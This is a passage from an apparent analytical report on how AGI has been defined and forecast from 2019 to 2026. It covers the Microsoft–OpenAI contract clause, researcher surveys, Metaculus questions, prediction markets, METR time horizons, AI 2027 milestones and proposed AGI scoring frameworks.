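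The contract used the Charter's definition of AGI without filling its gaps, so OpenAI's board could have found a reading to support either answer on whether AGI had been reached. That was tolerable while AGI seemed remote, but by 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion.

### 2023: the $100 billion test

An undisclosed 2023 agreement reportedly added a second condition. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion. This evidence is less solid than the court exhibit containing the 2019 wording, because it is a news report about documents OpenAI gave to investors. According to The Decoder's summary, the profit figure supplements the older definition, so a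 system would still have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and $100 billion was roughly the total it could owe them. A declaration of AGI could therefore come only once OpenAI's systems were able to generate enough money to cover that total.

Profit has poor construct validity as a measure of general intelligence. A simple but popular program could earn $100 billion over the years, while a highly intelligent system might earn nothing if OpenAI gave it away or if competitors sold equally intelligent ones at cost.

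A profit figure is easier to defend as a contract term. Willison points out that companies whose agreement depends on knowing when AGI has arrived need something "a little more concrete" than the Charter's definition. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI redefine the meaning of AGI* similarly guesses that both sides wanted a milestone they could measure. A court can have an accountant examine a company's books, but it would struggle to find anyone who could certify that a machine outperforms humans at most work. Microsoft also needed to know how long it would have to earn back its investment, and a profit figure is directly relevant to that.

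The reported condition, however, was the *ability* to generate the profits, so applying it would require a forecast of prices, costs and competition over an unstated number of years. A system that made $5 billion a year in profit would take 20 years to reach the total, and one that made $25 billion would take four. OpenAI could also lower its profits for years by spending its income on more computers.

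The clause had begun as a limit on Microsoft, but in practice the test protected Microsoft's returns by pushing back any declaration of AGI. OpenAI was losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. One of The Information's sources said Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse".

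### The dispute of 2025

Microsoft reportedly worried in 2025 that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. This is a little puzzling if AGI required $100 billion in profits, because OpenAI was losing money. The word "ability" in the definition may have allowed OpenAI to rely on projections, or the press accounts of the contract may be incomplete. Outsiders can't tell because the 2023 agreement isn't public.

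The board still made the decision, and Fortune describes this power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. Such leverage would have been useful to OpenAI, which was seeking Microsoft's support for turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The Decoder reported that OpenAI refused to give up the clause. The contract also reportedly barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030. The two sides apparently also considered raising the threshold from AGI to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This would have benefited Microsoft by delaying the cut-off further.

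Futurism, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought his company was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone would get there. Each man's view suited his company's interests under the clause, so outsiders can learn little from either about the state of the technology.

### October 2025: the expert panel

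In September 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum, saying only that they were working towards a definitive agreement (Microsoft, 2025). They signed that agreement in October. Its main change to the AGI clause was to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft also received a roughly 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, in the restructured company, and permission to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

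Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, reported that the panel's finding would trigger major shifts in how the companies shared technology and revenue. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published didn't all depend on the same event, though:

| Term | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP, and its exclusive hosting of the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models | Until "AGI" |
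| Limits on computing for models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP in order to reach AGI | Until a declaration of AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 in any case |

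OpenAI had the most to gain from an early finding of AGI, because its payments to Microsoft would end. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put them at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. On revenue of $10 billion, that is $2 billion. Microsoft would lose the payment, but because it owned 27% of OpenAI, its shares could gain up to $0.54 billion in value. Its net loss would then be about $1.5 billion. Microsoft therefore still preferred a late finding, though less strongly than a partner with no shares would have. It also no longer risked losing the models, which had been the main danger under the 2019 terms. On the published wording, a declaration would have helped Microsoft by lifting the limits on its computing.

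Under the published terms, the panel could reject a premature claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, but it could not start a review itself. If OpenAI built AGI without declaring it, no review would take place. The payments gave OpenAI a good reason to declare AGI, and the companies may have thought that sufficient. Anyone who hoped the contract would alert the public to AGI would have wanted the panel to be able to start a review too.

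Critics focused on how little the companies had disclosed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that they had not published the panel's members, criteria or standards, or a clear definition of AGI. The article also noted that OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one step in a series of increasingly useful systems. The contract still required a single yes-or-no verdict. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* argued that AGI had become a bargaining chip, a label the companies could apply or withdraw as it suited them. Siegler was less critical and thought the panel was a better way to make the decision than a board with a conflict of interest, but wondered who would sit on it and how they could define something that nobody else could.

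The companies seem to have had less freedom to apply the AGI label than critics charged, because their interests in the verdict were opposed and each had a reason to reject a panel that the other controlled. Commercial arbitration often works this way, with private proceedings and arbitrators acceptable to both sides. The companies also had a definition, since they referred to "the contractual definition of AGI" a few months later, although they didn't publish it. The complaint about secrecy is much stronger. A private definition can settle a dispute between two companies, but forecasters and regulators could have checked almost nothing about a finding of AGI made by unnamed experts under unpublished criteria.

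### 2026: the end of the clause

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main cloud competitors. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the October terms still held, including the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. The revenue share would also cover income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. A declaration of AGI would therefore have had the same effects as before, but OpenAI's growing business with Microsoft's rivals gave both companies more to gain or lose from one.

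By then Altman had said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that the world hadn't changed much, according to The Daily Star. Judging by the February statement, the remark had no contractual effect. Altman could talk about AGI quite freely as long as OpenAI didn't make the formal declaration that would have brought in the panel.

The Daily Star saw a further problem in OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. If a panel could end payments worth a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, investors would have to guess its verdict to value the company. Microsoft's shareholders had the same problem, because Microsoft would lose those payments.

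The companies removed the uncertainty by amending their agreement on April 27, 2026, the day after Altman's new principles appeared. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but only up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI a revenue share.

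OpenAI lost the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, but gained the cap and the freedom to sell elsewhere. Microsoft lost its exclusive position in return for payments that no declaration could cut short. Under the published terms, what either company pays and which models Microsoft may use no longer depend on when AGI is declared or who decides.

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, came to the same conclusion. This is an inference, since the announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. The inference is sound for the payments and the licence to models. However, the announcement also leaves out Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which under the October terms could end when the panel verified AGI.

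This history gives some support to the suspicion that companies revise AGI milestones to suit their business plans. OpenAI's restructuring introduced the panel, and the 2026 agreement made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of AGI while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. But two companies with conflicting interests negotiated these changes, and the 2026 agreement did not redefine AGI. When the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model was AGI came up in September 2026, none of the payments depended on whether it was true.

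## How forecasts of AGI depend on the definition, 2016 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate the role of AGI in their contract because the contract bound only the two of them. Forecasters have less freedom to change a definition, because their new dates can't then be compared with the old ones. But if they keep the old definition, it may stop fitting the systems that companies build.

### Ten years apart without a disagreement

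Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree on everything technical. They expect AI to do all desk work as well as the best experts by 2029. They also expect robots to be able to do every manual job by 2034, at a cost of $160 an hour that then halves every two and a half years. People do the same jobs for slightly more than $40 an hour.

Ana defines AGI as AI that matches top experts at cognitive tasks, so she forecasts it for 2029. Ben defines it as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. He forecasts it for 2039 because the robots' cost must halve twice, from $160 to $40, which takes five years.

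Ana's earlier date doesn't show that she is more optimistic than Ben, because they define AGI differently. A sceptic who didn't expect AI to master desk work until 2036 could use Ana's definition and still give an earlier date than Ben. Dates given by company leaders call for the same caution, since they often use their own definitions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Ben's definition comes from the best-known surveys of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts. The first survey, in 2016, went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the survey's two questions about the end point of AI progress. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives once unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation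 of labor, which arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone chose to use them.

AI Impacts averaged the respondents' probabilities and found the year in which the average reached 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
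| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labor should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reviews the earlier surveys, describes the two questions as worded to be logically equivalent. If anything, full automation of labor should come first, because HLMI also covers tasks that no one does as a job.

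The most likely explanation is that the two wordings made people think of different things. "Every task" is abstract, but respondents who got the labor question also had to estimate when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date.

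The researchers therefore don't seem to have had a settled date in mind. The 2023 gap between the two questions is about five times the 13-year drop in the HLMI date that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports between 2022 and 2023. The drop is still informative, because the wording was the same in both years and the date from the other question also fell, by 48 years. The surveys are better evidence of a shift toward earlier forecasts than of when any particular system will arrive.

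A survey in late 2019 also suggests that respondents pay limited attention to the exact wording. The survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now, and did not require them to be cheaper than humans. That is an easier standard than the 2016 survey's "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), yet the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as in 2016.

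The 2023 answers predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so they are now mainly of historical interest. A newer source is LEAP, a recurring panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question about the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario. A scenario describes the forecast event more fully than "every task" does, though panelists can still disagree about which parts of it have to come true.

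### Metaculus and the slowest criterion

Metaculus scores its users' forecasts, so its questions, unlike those in a survey, need resolution criteria. It has two long-running questions about AGI, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and one on the first "general" system. Each has four criteria, and a single system has to meet all four.

| Question | Criterion | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|
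| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Badly. The contest no longer takes place, so someone has to decide what counts as an equivalent. |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Badly. The puzzles are public, so a model may have trained on them. |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | Badly. The score is easy, but nobody can readily check the limit for a model trained on much of the internet. |
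| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Fairly well. It tests learning, but developers have little reason to run it. |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine | Well. It is still demanding, though someone has to organise it. |
| General | Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | Well. It requires physical skill, and anyone can see whether the car is finished. |
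| General | Score 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam questions | Badly. The questions are public, and researchers have found errors in the answer key. |
| General | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Badly. This is another old public benchmark. |

Because a system must meet all the criteria, each question resolves only when the last one is met. If four independent criteria each have an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2027, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The last criterion may also be one that machines could easily meet but nobody has tested. For example, training a leading model on an old video game would cost money and bring the developer little benefit.

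The forecasts suggest that Metaculus users worry about whether anyone will run the tests, or how strictly the site will apply the criteria. In June 2025 the median date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was February 7, 2027, and forecasters gave a 25% chance that the milestone would come by November 20, 2025, but it did not. By June 2026 the median had moved 16 months later, to June 23, 2028. These worries are a more plausible reason for the shift than disappointment with AI, which had become much more capable over that year.

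In July 2026 both questions were still open. The Metaculus median for the weakly general system had moved earlier again, to September 3, 2027, and the median for the general system was November 8, 2030. The second date is about three years later partly because the general system must also be able to assemble a toy Ferrari. Most definitions based on cognitive tasks would not require this, so the later date is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do office work.

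### Leaving it to judges

One way to avoid outdated benchmarks is to describe the abilities in ordinary language and let people decide. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did this in a bet dated December 30, 2024. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

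1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about them that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, meaning invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
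5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

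Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it fails. The winner also donates his own stake to a charity of his choice. At these stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The 54 people who had forecast the outcome on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* by January 2025 gave him a 17% chance. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's own beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence.

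The terms address several problems with the Metaculus questions. The two men must agree on the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, since people also need to see films before they can write them. The terms exclude tasks that require physical action. After a mathematician raised concerns about the tenth task, the two men narrowed it and suggested that success would mean converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

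Brundage can lose only two tasks, so he needs AI to succeed at one or more of the three that refer to the standards of famous prizes, even if it does everything else. These three are the hardest to judge, because two well-read judges could easily disagree about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, while a computer can check a formal proof. They also require much more than ordinary human ability, so Brundage could lose the bet even if AI met most of the definitions of AGI in this field. Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

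### Markets on what OpenAI will say

Some prediction markets settle without any assessment of an AI system's ability. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 15 cents suggests that traders put its probability at about 15%. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed prices of 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Despite the title, the contracts pay out if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source used to settle them.

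This is easier to check than a definition, but it makes the price a forecast of a company's statement. Two traders can agree on the price and still disagree about how likely AGI is. Suppose one thinks OpenAI has a 40% chance of building AGI by the deadline. She thinks there is a 20% chance it would announce AGI if it had built it, and a 5% chance if it hadn't. Her probability of an announcement is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 11%. Another trader gives AGI only a 10% chance but thinks OpenAI would be 65% likely to announce it. With the same 5% chance of a false announcement, his total is 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05, which is also 11%.

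The price therefore also depends on OpenAI's lawyers, investors and contracts. Until April 2026, for example, a formal declaration could have started the process for ending OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. A change to such a contract could move the price even if AI's capabilities stayed the same.

It can be hard to tell whether a statement counts as an announcement of AGI. In April 2026 traders thought an announcement that year unlikely, despite Altman's podcast remark about having built AGI, so they evidently didn't expect casual comments to count. A similar market on Polymarket stood at 12% in early June. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which examines how the market settles, lists no specific source for the outcome and no tie-break if sources conflict. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless another person disputes it. The remarks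 of September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra raised the same difficulty. These markets depended on who had spoken and whether they spoke for OpenAI, not on the model's abilities.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

Since 2025 many forecasters have turned to narrower milestones that they can measure more often. The most influential measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed it as a way to express AI ability in human terms, because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world.

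METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

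An AI agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success. In symbols:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes.

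A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

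METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger task set, gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, almost the same as the original version. Recent progress has been faster. The original version gave 165 days for models since 2023, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires about 3.4 doublings, which take 22 months at the slowest of these rates and 13 or 14 at the fastest.

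By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few failures, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models.

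Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months of progress at the rates above. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast for 2030, but would matter a great deal if a safety measure had to start at a horizon of exactly 40 hours.

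Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

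The larger limitation is the kind of work METR measures. Its tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people it times are also new to the problem, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an employee who knows the project. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

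METR's update of November 20, 2026 addressed both the shortage of hard tasks and the lack of messy ones by adding far longer and more open-ended tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, one new task was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon is still growing exponentially, so a forecaster who extrapolates it will expect AGI sooner than one who thinks judgment is the main obstacle.

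### The superhuman coder and its successors

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, also used narrower milestones. It describes AI taking over AI research step by step, starting with the superhuman coder. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in its *AI 2027 Update*, quotes the definition of a superhuman coder as a system that can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", only much faster and more cheaply. FutureSearch treats this as a proxy for AGI, which is a loose use of the term because such a system might be unable to do tasks other than coding.

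The AI Futures Project later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, his median was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the milestone would take until at least October 2070.

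The August update also relied less on METR's time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest model assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

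The result depends heavily on the starting point. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.2, the extra speed would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date would be a year later, in about May 2029. Anthropic's employees, however, reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey.

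These forecasts also assume that governments don't slow AI development. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that its authors had previously been unclear about this, and that they decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as was technically feasible. If governments do slow development, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecast dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The group took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

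Their new forecast was mainly about a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

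Whether *AI 2027* was too fast depends on the measure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities the scenario forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to 75%. However, Lifland and colleagues put the world five months ahead of the scenario in November, as measured by the speed-up of AI research.

The authors care about AI speeding up its own development, and the newer milestones are closer to that than AGI is. But they are harder for outsiders to check than whether an AI can assemble a model Ferrari. Only the company knows which researchers it would rather keep, and it may never have to choose. Even the estimate that changed the November forecast came from a study of Anthropic that Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted.

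## Scales and scores for measuring progress toward AGI, 2023 to 2026

A milestone such as the Automated Coder has either been reached or not, so it doesn't measure the progress made before that point. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to measure that progress more directly, including scales of named levels, a percentage score, and a series of puzzles whose makers release a harder version when AI systems do well on the current one.

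### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine ways of defining AGI, including Turing's test and OpenAI's Charter, and proposed a framework usually called Levels of AGI. It rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks they can do that well. A system doesn't need to do physical tasks to count as general, but it must be able to learn new skills.

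| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that followed simple rules | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
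| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, not to everyone. If 2% of adults can sight-read music, a program at the 50th percentile reads better than half of them, so it outperforms 99% of all adults but is still rated only Competent. Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, which is a much easier standard than beating 90% of people who can draw.

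A general system has to reach the stated percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, so its level can depend on what share counts as "most". Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten and at the 20th on the other four. It is an Expert AGI if six tasks are enough, but an Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if nine are required. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%, and declined to give a number.

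"Levels of AGI" deliberately leaves the benchmark for others to build. It doesn't specify which tasks to include or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. It recommends that testers keep adding tasks, because no fixed list can cover everything a general system might do. Without a benchmark, a system's level is a matter of judgment, and a developer that had promised to add safeguards at "Expert AGI" could argue for a long time about whether its system had reached that level.

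The levels help sort out older disagreements. Morris and colleagues placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level and OpenAI's at Virtuoso, and thought Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had in mind. But the labels can confuse people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the framework as placing the systems of the time below any level of genuine AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI.

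Another weakness is that the framework has five grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. A system that can do 30 kinds of office work but no science doesn't fit well in either category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality into five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

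The DeepMind framework rates autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" through Tool, Consultant, Collaborator and Expert to Agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A driving instructor, for example, may want a car with no automation even when self-driving cars are everywhere. Separating autonomy from capability avoids a difficulty in OpenAI's Charter, which includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI. Under the DeepMind framework, a law that requires a human signature on every loan lowers the software's autonomy but not its capability level.

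### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI introduced its own ladder to employees at a company meeting in July 2024. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes the five steps:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents that can take actions.
4. AI that can aid in invention.
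5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Executives reportedly told the staff that OpenAI was on the first step and close to the second.

The steps describe roles a system could fill, which are much easier to picture than a percentile. A business might well care more about whether it can hand a job to an AI agent than about how the agent compares with the 90th percentile of its staff. But because each role combines ability with autonomy, a system needn't reach the steps in order. A simple share-trading program takes actions, which sounds like step three, but it can't solve the problems a doctoral student can. The steps also lack pass marks, so "an entire organisation" could mean a corner shop or an airline.

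OpenAI's list of steps doesn't include AGI. Goldman wonders whether AGI arrives at step four, step five or later, and suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be careful, since Microsoft's licence still depended on the OpenAI board's decision about AGI, and tying AGI to a numbered step would have made that decision harder to control.

### A percentage score

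In October 2025, 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety tried to quantify the distance to AGI. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, uses a well-educated adult as its standard. They identified the abilities this standard involves using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists use to design most major intelligence tests.

CHC theory comes from a century of factor analysis. Researchers give many people many tests and look for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at mazes also tend to be good at rotating shapes in their heads, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

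Hendrycks and his co-authors derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so that a full score of 100% means AGI:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
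| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
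| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result. The tasks test whether a system retains what it learned earlier, such as a person's name from yesterday or an accounting format discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 had extensive knowledge from its training but no appreciable ability to learn afterwards. The paper compares this to amnesia, because users have to repeat background information in each new conversation.

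A score of 100% requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the mathematics includes calculus. The paper acknowledges that 100% represents mastery of every tested area, not just a college degree, so many graduates would score lower.

Hendrycks and his co-authors define tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals. The published score for GPT-5 also changed slightly from the 58% given in an early version of the paper.

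*A Definition of AGI* predicted that no system was likely to reach 100% within a year, but in August 2026 its website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. No 2026 model had an official score, so it was unknown whether the 43-point gap to 100% had narrowed.

### What an average can hide

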